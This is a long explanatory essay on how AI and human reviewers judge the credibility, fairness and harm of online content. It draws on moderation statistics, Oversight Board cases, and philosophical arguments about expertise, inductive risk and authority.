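# Who decides what counts as credible: human oversight of AI that judges information

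## What is being judged, and where people can stand in the process

Every large online platform has rules about what people may post, and some procedure for applying them. Content moderation is the applying: the platform removes a post, restricts who can see it, labels it or leaves it up. Information governance is a wider term for all the rules and procedures that settle which content people see, how prominently, and with what label. (The same phrase also names the management of a company's records, which is another subject.)

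Software played a fairly small part in content moderation at first. According to the digital rights group EFF, early tools filtered spam, blocked listed words, or matched uploads against known child abuse images and terrorist material. In 2017 Facebook described its "fairly recent" use of AI to find violent extremist posts. In 2020 the pandemic cut the number of human moderators just as social media use rose, and platforms automated much more of the work, which has stayed automated. By 2024 machines made most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

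Between April and June 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users published, according to company figures reported in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Automated systems detected 97.4% of the violations, though a person may still review what they detect before a decision is made. The best public count of decisions comes from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each one. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion statements over 180 days, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. That count includes online shops, and unsafe or prohibited products are among the violations reported most often.

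The 43% may well be too low. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. X marked nearly all of its decisions as non-automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but classified no statement as fully automated.

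### Credible, fair, harmful

Credibility, fairness and harm are separate questions, and a post can pass on one and fail on another.

Credibility is how far a claim or source deserves belief on the available evidence. The Oversight Board reviewed a video of Joe Biden, then US president, placing an "I voted" sticker on his granddaughter. Someone had looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. The issue was whether viewers should believe the clip as a record of what happened. Credibility is distinct from truth, because even a carefully sourced report may turn out to be wrong.

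Fairness concerns how a text treats its subject. If a news report on a strike quotes only the employer, every sentence may be accurate and the report can still mislead readers about the dispute. To call the report unfair, a judge needs a view of what the reporter left out and how much weight it deserved.

Harm is different again, because a harmful post may contain no claim to check. For example, the Board dealt with a Facebook post in Polish that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. The Board read it as advocating the suicide of transgender people.

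The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The Oversight Board thought a label could be enough for the Biden clip, where the danger was that viewers would take it as genuine. It found labels insufficient for fake intimate images of real women, because sharing and viewing those images does harm whether or not anyone believes they are real.

Judging a claim also differs from judging a source. The outside fact-checkers whose ratings Meta uses rate individual pieces of content, with verdicts such as "False", "Altered", "Partly false" and "Missing context". A source rating scores the reliability of a whole outlet or website. It takes much less work to apply because it covers every article the outlet publishes, including those that no rater has read. For the same reason, it will be wrong whenever a reliable outlet makes a mistake or a poor one gets a story right. Governments are also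 interested in judging sources. In July 2026, RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) noted that the United Kingdom had floated new rules for "trustworthy" sources.

### The steps from rule to appeal

Systems that judge content differ a good deal in detail, but they share a sequence of steps.

1. Someone writes the standard, the criterion by which the system will judge content. Often there is a public version and a longer internal one for reviewers.
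2. People label examples as meeting the standard or breaking it. A classifier, which is a program that assigns content to a category, learns from these labels. A language model, an AI system trained on text, can read a written rule and apply it without such training, but its operator still needs human labels to find out how often it is right.
3. The software scores new content, usually with a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the item is to break the standard.
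4. The system routes each case. Above a chosen threshold it acts by itself or sends the case to a person, which engineers call deferral. Meta puts the queue in order by such things as severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely a violation is, according to Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, a legal study of human involvement in moderation.
5. A human reviewer looks at the cases that arrive and decides them.
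6. The platform publishes the outcome: the post stays, disappears, drops in the ranking or carries a label.
7. The user may appeal. In the EU users filed 165 million appeals through platforms' internal procedures over about two years, and 30% succeeded, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) records.

The sequence is also circular. Vargas Penagos explains that when a reviewer at Meta finds that a post breaks a policy, the reviewer labels it, and that label becomes part of the data for the next round of training. A mistake at the fifth step can therefore affect the second.

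### Two kinds of error, and who says what an error is

A false positive is an action against content that meets the standard. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, an Instagram user in Brazil had posted photographs showing the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allowed nudity for that purpose, and the image had "Breast Cancer" written in Portuguese at the top, but a nudity classifier removed it. Meta then improved its detection of such context. Over 30 days in 2023, the change sent human reviewers about 2,500 items that the system would previously have removed.

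A false negative is a failure to act against content that breaks the standard. The Polish post was a false negative because Meta's automated systems missed the coded reference to suicide and the company at first left the post up.

Engineers summarise the two errors with precision and recall. Precision is the share of actions that were correct, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of standard-breaking content that was acted on, so false negatives lower it. According to figures collected by Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated systems in the EU. This means that 96 of every 100 posts the systems acted against broke the rules, and that the systems caught 52 of every 100 rule-breaking posts. Raising the threshold for action usually raises precision and lowers recall.

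Accuracy, the share of all items that a system classifies correctly, can be misleading when violations are rare. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 for user content but a recall of 0.0015, meaning that its systems missed nearly every violation. If both numbers come from the same test, only about one item in a hundred broke the rules, so a system that never acted would have been about as accurate.

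The error rate also depends on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content, but the same mistakes amounted to about one in ten of the pieces it removed. Meta's more recent *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means about eight or nine of every hundred removals were wrong.

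All these ratios depend on knowing which posts actually broke the standard. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples the content it has acted against and has people label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. The result is a reference label, the human judgement that engineers treat as the right answer when they train or test a system. They often call it "ground truth", although it may reflect only a two-to-one majority.

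Reference labels change when the people who assign them start labelling differently. In late 2025 the measured share of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples, so users may not have posted anything different. Meta has since begun to use AI in this measurement as well.

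### Deciding, checking or setting the rules

People can hold very different positions in this sequence. An expert group advising the EU named three of them in 2019, and Vargas Penagos applies the names to moderation.

A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. This is the oldest arrangement. John Milton, writing against the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England, thought that a censor would have to be "studious, learned, and judicious" and would find the work "tedious and unpleasing". The work is still tedious, and many moderators also have to look at violent and degrading material all day. But the volume of material is a larger obstacle. TikTok's 42.2 billion videos in a quarter come to about 460 million a day. If each reviewer could judge a thousand videos a day, the company would need about 460,000 reviewers working every day.

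With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while people monitor it and can step in. In moderation, reviewers generally check a sample of decisions or take the doubtful cases. A reviewer who sees only doubtful cases never sees a post that the software has wrongly scored as harmless with high confidence, unless a user reports it or someone samples the content that the system left alone. The human share of content review is shrinking at Meta, where AI did half of the work by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026).

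A human "in command" decides whether and how to use the system, sets its rules and audits its results. This person may never rule on a single post, but can notice things that individual cases don't reveal. Late in 2025, for example, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives at Meta. Only someone watching the totals could see that the system was broken, because a single wrongly flagged post would have looked like an ordinary mistake to the person reviewing it.

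A person's job title may not reflect their actual position in the process. A reviewer who nominally decides every case but approves whatever the software proposes is a rubber stamp. Legal scholars call this arrangement "quasi-automation". Conversely, someone far from an individual case may in effect decide it in advance by choosing a threshold or writing an exception.

### A speech in the Pakistani parliament

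On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a video on Facebook of a politician addressing parliament. The country was in turmoil after the arrest of a former prime minister, and elections were approaching. The politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged" (Meta, *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech*, 2024). He compared the hangings to an ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to calm the Nile's floods, and he counted himself among the guilty. Users shared the video about 20,000 times.

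The standard was Meta's policy on violence and incitement, which forbids threats that could lead to death. It had an exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat, including news reports. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) points out that when the outlet posted the video, this exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidelines. Users could not have known about it until December 2023, when Meta added it to the public rules.

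Between June and September 2023, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times, and each flag created a report for review. Ordinary reviewers looked at two of the 45 reports. One found no violation, and the other found that the post broke the policy.

For many accounts, the second verdict would probably have been enough to bring the post down. But this outlet was in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts a further review, so the video stayed up while it awaited that review. Meta's policy and subject specialists then decided that it broke no rules. They had more than a single alarming line to consider, since the outlet had posted ten minutes of the speech with a caption that described the stir in parliament without endorsing the call. Meta added that it would have allowed the post as newsworthy even if it had broken a rule.

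Meta itself referred the case to the Board, as no user had appealed. The Board asked the company 18 written questions and consulted linguists and experts on Pakistan, who advised that Pakistani politicians commonly use this sort of provocative language. In April 2024 the Board upheld the decision to leave the post up, because a news outlet had shared it to inform people and because the threat was figurative and named no specific target. By then the video had been online for almost eleven months and the election was over.

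Not everyone with local knowledge agreed. In *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)*, a submission from Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, Khan (2024) argued that Meta should have taken the video down. The choice of reference label therefore determines whether removing the video would have been a false positive, as the Board's ruling implies, or leaving it up was a false negative, as Khan's view implies.

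Many people took part in this case, but most of them did not affect whether the video stayed online. The first reviewer's verdict did not settle the matter, the second reviewer's had no effect, and the Board confirmed what Meta had already done. The outcome depended on the specialists and on whoever had earlier put the outlet on the cross-check list, without which the specialists might never have seen the post. For any system of this kind, it is therefore more important to identify the step at which a human decision determines the outcome than to count the people involved.

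## Are these judgements matters of fact, and who is entitled to make them?

The Oversight Board and Khan disagreed about whether Meta should have left the Pakistani politician's speech online, although anyone could check his words on the recording. Perhaps one of them was wrong, as a person can be wrong about the date of an election. Or perhaps the question has no correct answer, and they only had different attitudes to violent rhetoric. Authority is a separate issue, because even if Khan was right about the speech, it isn't obvious that Khan should have decided what Facebook's users could watch. Arguments about moderation tend to confuse the two issues, so people who want to deny a company or a government the power to judge feel they must also deny that there is a correct answer.

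### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Calling an act bad evaluates it but conveys almost nothing else, while calling it selfish also conveys that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. Philosophers call "bad" a thin concept and "selfish" a thick one, using terms Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "cruel" and "tactful" as further examples of thick concepts, and "gullible" and "open-minded" as thick concepts that concern belief.

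"Fair" is clearly a thick term when applied to a news report. Whether a report is fair depends on facts such as whom the reporter quoted, but a complete list of those people would not settle the question.

Calling a post harmful involves a claim about its effects and a judgement about what matters. Whether posts like the Polish one about the curtains make suicide more likely is a hard empirical question, but which setbacks should count as harm depends on values. An honest review can drive away half of a restaurant's customers, and few people would want a platform to remove it for that reason.

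"Credible" is the closest of the three to plain description. It is still evaluative, because calling a claim credible means that people ought to give it some belief, but this "ought" is about evidence, not morals. Two people with opposite politics can check the original footage to see whether somebody looped the Biden clip, and they will get the same answer.

Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive part of a word like "rude" or "lewd" can always be separated from the evaluative part. If it can, software could detect the facts and people could supply the values. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some evaluations follow from facts. On her view, anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Critics answer with words whose values they reject. A person can agree, for example, that something is an overt sexual display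 and refuse to condemn it as lewd. Foot's defenders could reply that refusing to use a word does not make it false of the thing, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever anyone calls it. The same kind of disagreement arises in moderation when a user accepts every fact about a removed photograph but rejects the idea of decency behind the rule.

John McDowell's argument is more troubling for anyone who writes rules. He imagined an outsider who cannot share, even in imagination, the outlook that gives a community's moral word its point. He thought this outsider could memorise past uses of the word but not predict how the community would apply it to new cases. If he is right, no checklist of neutral features, however long, will pick out exactly the unfair reports. A language model might still learn to apply a community's words much as its members do, though this needs testing. It learns from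 a vast amount of human argument and might pick up enough of the community's outlook that way.

### Disputes that argument does not settle

People also argue about how to use some evaluative words, with good reasons on several sides, without ever settling the matter. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) illustrated this with an imaginary game like skittles, which has no scores or judges and whose champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each has supporters who insist that theirs is the way to play. The supporters all use "the champions" to mean the team that plays the game best, but they have no common method for deciding which team that is.

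Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is open, meaning that new circumstances may change what counts as achieving it in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and uses it against them.
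6. All sides accept the authority of some original example, or exemplar, from which their uses descend.
7. The competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or improve the original achievement.

The last two conditions exclude mere confusion, where people use one word for two different things and could stop arguing once they noticed.

Fairness in reporting fits Gallie's conditions well. It includes accuracy, giving each side a hearing, and giving each side space in proportion to its evidence. An editor who gives priority to hearing each side will invite a climate sceptic to the debate, while one who gives priority to evidence may think the invitation unfair to viewers. Both can appeal to the same tradition of good journalism. Gallie's example of social justice is similar, because some people understand it as rewarding merit and others as providing a decent life for everyone who cooperates.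 Only the seventh condition is doubtful. Gallie allowed that such a competition might do too much harm, for instance if it produced "savage political cleavages" between the teams' supporters.

"Harmful" fits Gallie's account less well, because harm is not an achievement and there is no admired original that all sides are trying to live up to. Many disputes about harm are also partly about causes, so evidence could narrow them. The remaining disagreement is often about priorities, such as how much offence to tolerate for the sake of open debate, and this seems to meet Gallie's third condition.

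Most judgements about whether a particular claim is credible fall outside Gallie's category of essentially contested concepts. He contrasted disputes over such concepts with disputes between rival scientific hypotheses, which usually end in what he called a "judicial knock-out" because scientists broadly agree on how to test the hypotheses. Fact-checkers have similar methods for checking quotations and the dates of photographs. The credibility of a whole outlet is more contestable. Two raters may rank the same outlets differently because one cares most about how they correct errors and the other about who owns them.

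None of this shows that contested questions lack right answers. People disagree about evolution, and nobody concludes from this that species have no history. In ethics too, disagreement can come from ignorance, self-interest or bias. The sceptic needs a stronger premise, and J. L. Mackie offered one in 1977. He argued that differences between moral codes are better explained by people growing up in different ways of life than by some people perceiving a moral reality more clearly than others. His argument is serious, but it depends on a claim about the best explanation that sceptics must defend case by case, and some moral differences disappear once people agree on the circumstances. Gallie held that no general principle decides between the contestants, but he thought their arguments were respectable, so he did not reduce the dispute to taste.

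A company that defines "fair" for its reviewers has therefore taken a side. It may be the right one, but the company can't claim to be only reporting the word's established meaning.

### How sure is sure enough

If the philosopher Richard Rudner was right, even a purely factual verdict involves a value judgement. Because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, he argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

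Three years later, Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that acceptance requires value judgements, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others rather than accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey's example of such a decision is a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. Suppose a pleasant afternoon would be as good for the skater as a soaking would be bad. Weighting each outcome by its likelihood gives 4 × 1 in favour of skating and 1 × 1 against, so the skater should try the ice. If a soaking were ten times as bad, the same evidence and belief would give 4 in favour and 10 against, so the skater should stay on the bank.

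The consequences of a mistake differ from one decision to another, so a scientist can't accept or reject a hypothesis in a way that suits everyone who might act on it. In Jeffrey's example of testing a batch of polio vaccine, a given probability that the batch contains no live virus might justify a vet in injecting a monkey but not a doctor in injecting a child. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, either the vet or the doctor gets the wrong advice.

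Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that reporting a probability of 0.9 already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.9. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that his view faced "great difficulties". The view needs a satisfactory theory of probability, which he did not think anyone had. It also fits badly with ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation.

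Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. A fact-checker choosing between "False" and "Partly false" is in much the same position, because turning a degree of confidence into a category means deciding which error would be worse. Henschen, by contrast, maintains in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's supporters have never refuted Jeffrey or Isaac Levi. Levi held that only decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements, not decisions about what to believe.

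Much of this dispute doesn't matter for content moderation, however, because removing a post, lowering its rank and attaching a warning are all actions on any view. Even if Jeffrey and Levi are right about science, someone at a platform must weigh the two kinds of error, and in automated systems that judgement is built into a numerical threshold. For credibility, a platform could adapt Jeffrey's proposal by publishing how likely a claim is to be false and letting readers decide how to act on the estimate. This would not work for a post that endangers someone other than the reader, because that person has no say in the reader's threshold.

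### The case for experts

If some people know much more than others about vaccines, elections or video editing, it seems unreasonable not to let them judge claims about those subjects. Plato compared politics to medicine for this reason, since we don't diagnose illnesses by vote. But the rest of us must first work out who the experts are, and we lack the knowledge to check their answers.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the most influential account of how a novice can decide which expert to trust. For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a field and can use them to answer new questions. A novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other can draw on five kinds of evidence: how well each handles the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials and ratings they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

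Interests are often the easiest of these to check. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Counting heads is less reliable than it looks. Suppose that one expert, X, believes a claim, and that a second, Y, agrees. Goldman showed that what Y adds to the evidence depends on a ratio:

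P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y copies X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement is equally likely either way (0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1) and adds no evidence. A guru with a thousand such followers therefore provides only as much evidence as one person. Likewise, agreement between fact-checkers counts for more when they have worked independently. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. But Coady accepts that simply counting how many people hold each view is often a bad way to decide between them.

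Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Most people cannot check today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something, even if nobody else understands the method.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that lay people can apply these criteria when they most need them. An industry spokesman may out-argue a real climate scientist. People who reject the consensus on climate accuse its supporters of groupthink, meaning that their opinions are not independent. Assessing this accusation requires knowing how much scientists in that field should rely on each other, and they all rely on each other a great deal. In Levy's view, the criteria help people extend trust from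 sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources will use the criteria to find more wrong sources.

I find Levy's objection strong against the idea that each reader can pick out the experts unaided.

It has less force against institutions that publish their past verdicts, as a fact-checking organisation can, because critics can then look for errors. But this works only for claims that can later be checked. No later observation will show whether a report was fair, so the case for experts is much stronger for credibility than for fairness.

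Expertise also depends on whom people have been willing to believe. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury refuses to believe despite the evidence. If a profession has long discounted some people's testimony, its credentials and consensus will reflect that. Fricker's remedy is for hearers to notice the prejudice and correct for it, not to believe everybody equally. At a platform, this might mean asking whose reports reviewers tend to dismiss.

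### Being right and being in charge

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that being right would not put experts in charge, even if everyone could find them. He calls the contrary view the expert/boss fallacy and answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical knowledge.

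Estlund does not deny that political questions have better and worse answers. In earlier work, Estlund allowed that knowing the answer would give a person a claim to power "of some importance", though not a conclusive one. The claim fails because other people may reasonably doubt it. Even if the Pope knew God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Estlund requires a justification for coercion to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. "Qualified" excludes some people, such as those who believe their race should rule others, but includes many who are simply mistaken.

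Estlund argues that fairness alone can't justify democracy, because tossing a coin is also fair. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jury examines evidence and hears both sides, so it tends to get verdicts right, and people of many outlooks can recognise that it does. Within limits, its verdict is therefore binding even when it is wrong, so a jailer should not free a convicted prisoner whom the jailer privately thinks innocent.

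The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), replying that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the test of general acceptability assumes the democratic conclusion. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too, and said that the question about bosses can sometimes have a good answer. Caplan's suspicion seems partly right, since the test's result depends heavily on which points of view count as qualified, and Estlund leaves that open. Viehoff's argument against rule by experts, in *Authority and Expertise*, doesn't depend on which points of view are qualified. Viehoff argues that citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everybody.

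Estlund's argument concerns coercion, so it applies fully when a state orders a platform to delete a post, and much less to a label that readers can ignore. A company that removes posts on its own falls in between. It can say that users consented to its terms of service, but that consent is weak where people have no good alternative, and it doesn't cover someone who never joined but appears in a fake intimate image. Democratic procedure also has a practical weakness, because voters or their representatives can choose general rules but can't judge millions of posts a day. Somebody else will have to apply the rules.

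### Open argument without an arbiter

John Stuart Mill thought that nobody should have the power to settle such questions by silencing one side. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that whoever suppresses it assumes they cannot be wrong. The opinion may also be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it will come to hold the truth as a "dead dogma", without understanding the reasons for it.

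One might object that officials must act on their best judgement and can do so without claiming to be infallible. Mill replied that we may act on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but that banning such attempts removes the reason for our confidence. This is a strong argument against removing false claims but a very weak one against labelling them, because a warning adds to the debate and leaves the claim where anyone can defend it.

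Hannah Arendt (1967), in *Truth and Politics*, distinguished rational truths, such as those of mathematics, from factual truths about what people did. If every copy of Euclid disappeared, someone might work out the theorems again, but nobody could deduce Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution if the Soviet government had succeeded in erasing every record of it. Factual truth depends on witnesses and documents, so it is especially vulnerable to political power. Arendt thought free countries damaged it too, by treating unwelcome facts as opinions. "Freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed", she wrote. This limits Mill's case for open argument, which can test interpretations of an event only while people still have access to a record of it.

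Arendt looked to judges, universities and the press rather than a ministry of facts, because those institutions stand partly outside the struggle for power. The Reuters Institute (2026), in a paper on journalism and expertise, likewise wants democratic conversation to be both "truth-sensitive" and adversarial.

A large platform can't host an argument entirely without an arbiter, because it has to show posts in some order, and whatever comes first will get more attention. Mill's principle can support leaving a post up, but it gives little guidance about where to put it.

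### Letting each reader choose

A platform could instead let readers decide whose labels to see and which posts to hide. This answers Estlund's challenge because nobody has authority over anybody else. It also fits Jeffrey's point about the doctor and the vet, since readers know better than a platform what they will do with a claim and how much an error would harm them.

One objection is that choosing a rater presents the same problem the novice already faced. If Levy is right, most people will pick raters who resemble the sources they already trust, and those with the worst sources will get the least help. People may also let prejudice influence their choice, so that the speakers Fricker worried about lose their audience without any official silencing them. A defender of this choice can reply that adults are entitled to make poor decisions about what to believe, and that a central authority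 could make worse ones for everybody.

That reply fails where the person at risk is not the person choosing. A reader who hides fake intimate images doesn't help the woman in them, because other people can still see them. Individual choice is therefore a reasonable way to handle many labels about credibility and fairness, where reasonable people weigh things differently, but it can't replace shared rules about serious harm to others.

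### What people accept when asked

Social scientists use the term "perceived legitimacy" for whether people accept an authority, which they can measure. This is separate from whether people ought to accept it. Perceived legitimacy has practical value because people are more likely to comply with an unwelcome decision from an institution whose authority they accept.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, compared four ways of deciding what to remove from Facebook. They began with 58 real posts that might have broken rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, and chose nine that divided opinion in a preliminary survey. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, randomly varying whether the post stayed up and whether they attributed the decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts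 or a jury of users. Participants said, among other things, how far they trusted the process, whether they thought it could be impartial, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The researchers combined these answers into a scale with a range of 20 points.

Expert panels scored about 1.7 points above juries and 1.8 above algorithms. They also scored about one point above paid contractors, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected juries to do best because they saw them as independent and democratic, but many participants feared that jurors would impose their own views. Among participants, 51% named algorithms the most impartial of the four, but 34% named them the least trustworthy.

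Perceived legitimacy depended far more on whether people agreed with the decision than on who made it. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised it by about 7.4 points. Experts had roughly the same advantage whether or not people liked the outcome, and that advantage was far too small to make up for an unwelcome decision. This suggests that a better procedure alone may not reconcile users to removals they oppose.

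Pan and colleagues deliberately used disputed posts, which probably made the outcome matter more to participants than it would in routine cases. They also described each process only briefly and didn't specify the experts' field, which led one participant to ask "what are the experts experts in?" The preference for experts may therefore be a reaction to the word itself, and a real panel with known members and a record of unpopular rulings could receive less support.

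A more recent experiment found no overall preference between human and AI fact-checkers. McVerry (2026) reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that a team led by Penn State researchers showed 291 people in the United States six headlines in simulated social media posts. Labels attributed the fact-check to either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some participants saw the evidence that contradicted a false headline, some saw a warning about suspicious wording, and some saw no explanation.

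Participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally because their opposing assumptions about AI offset each other. They thought AI was objective and accurate but lacked human judgement. They trusted it more to spot telltale signs in a post's wording, and trusted people more to combine evidence from several sources. They also preferred some explanation to none.

The two experiments are compatible, because trusting a label is less demanding than accepting an algorithm's authority to remove a disputed post. Both measured people's beliefs about AI, which may be out of date. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the Penn State researchers, thinks AI can sift evidence from multiple sources much more efficiently than people, "despite what people think". If Sundar is right, participants preferred human fact-checkers for a task at which machines may already have the advantage. A platform that followed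 these preferences could assign the work badly, but if it ignored them, many users might reject its verdicts even when they were accurate.

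## How a principle becomes a rule that a machine can apply

Almost everyone at a platform could agree to "reduce misleading health claims", but applying that aim to a post requires several further decisions. "Reduce" might mean deleting posts or showing them to fewer people. A post might mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Someone has to decide whether diet advice counts as health, and whether a story about one's own blood test counts as a claim.

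### From an aim to a written policy

According to *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a technical guide by xinli95, a policy written for a language model usually has four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria and examples. Exceptions are normally part of the criteria, but they involve a separate choice.

Definitions settle what a policy covers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, defines two useful terms in its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. A claim is false if clear, credible evidence contradicts it, so that a reasonable person taking care would be unlikely to make it. Content is "egregiously misleading" if it would give an average reader a significantly distorted view, for example by leaving out overwhelming evidence on the other side. An article can therefore be egregiously misleading even if it contains no false sentences. To apply these definitions, the judge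 has to imagine what a careful person would claim or how an average reader would understand the content.

Criteria turn a definition into tests, and for health claims the hardest choice is whose evidence counts. If a platform measures posts against a national health agency's advice, reviewers will agree with each other more often, but the platform will repeat the agency's mistakes. It can instead tell reviewers to weigh the research themselves, but then it needs reviewers with the skill to evaluate research.

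Examples show where the boundary runs. They work best near a difficult decision, because nobody needs help with the easy cases.

Exceptions determine which other values can override the rule. Meta removes slurs but allows people to quote them in order to condemn or report them, or to use them about themselves, if the intention is clear. It adds, "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." Speakers could therefore lose legitimate posts, whereas leaving doubtful posts up could expose the people the slur describes to more abuse.

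Writing a principle out as detailed rules takes many words. Facebook's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to about 300 in May 2018 and about 1,600 by the end of 2024, as Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) show in *Bending the Rules*, a legal study of AI moderation. Meta cut it to roughly 1,300 in January 2025, when it relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. The shorter version is still detailed enough to include an exception for people who curse at a gender during a romantic break-up.

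### One post, three wordings

Imagine someone posts this: "I stopped my blood pressure tablets in March and switched to beetroot juice. This morning: 118 over 76. Funny what they don't tell you."

The platform wants to remove misleading health claims, and its drafters could base the rule on falsity, harm or intent. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a survey of laws on false information, uses all three to distinguish honest mistakes, deliberate deception, and true information used to hurt someone.

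Suppose the rule is "Remove health claims that clear evidence contradicts". A post about beetroot juice and the writer's blood pressure reading would stay up, because the reading is healthy, the writer may really have got it, and beetroot juice does seem to lower blood pressure a little.

If the rule is "Remove posts likely to lead readers to stop a prescribed treatment", the post comes down even if the reading is genuine, because a reader with dangerously high blood pressure might copy the writer and have a stroke.

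If the rule is "Remove health posts intended to deceive", the software can't judge intent from the text, so it sends the post to a human reviewer. The reviewer can look at the account and may discover that its owner sells beetroot powder. If the account gives no evidence of intent, the reviewer will have to guess.

Each wording also fails differently. The falsity rule leaves up true stories that could get people killed, the harm rule removes a post by a patient whose doctor approved the change, and the intent rule allows anyone to recommend a useless cure if they are sincere. An exception for personal experience would allow the patient's post, but people selling powder would soon learn to present their claims as personal experience.

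Abbas and colleagues found that earlier laws relied heavily on broad bans on "false information", while recent ones more often target particular harms such as deepfakes and election interference. Drafters who target specific harms have less need to decide what is true, but they have to predict what readers will do.

### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have long argued about how much the law should settle in advance. They distinguish rules from standards, and by "standard" they mean something narrower than any criterion for judging. A legal rule sets out in advance which facts decide a case, while a legal standard names a consideration and leaves whoever hears the case to apply it. In the usual example, a speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Most laws fall somewhere between the two.

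Keydar and colleagues explain that the choice between a rule and a standard affects who holds power. The people who draft a rule make the important decisions, and those who enforce it mostly check facts against categories. With a standard, police officers and judges make those decisions later, by weighing whatever seems relevant.

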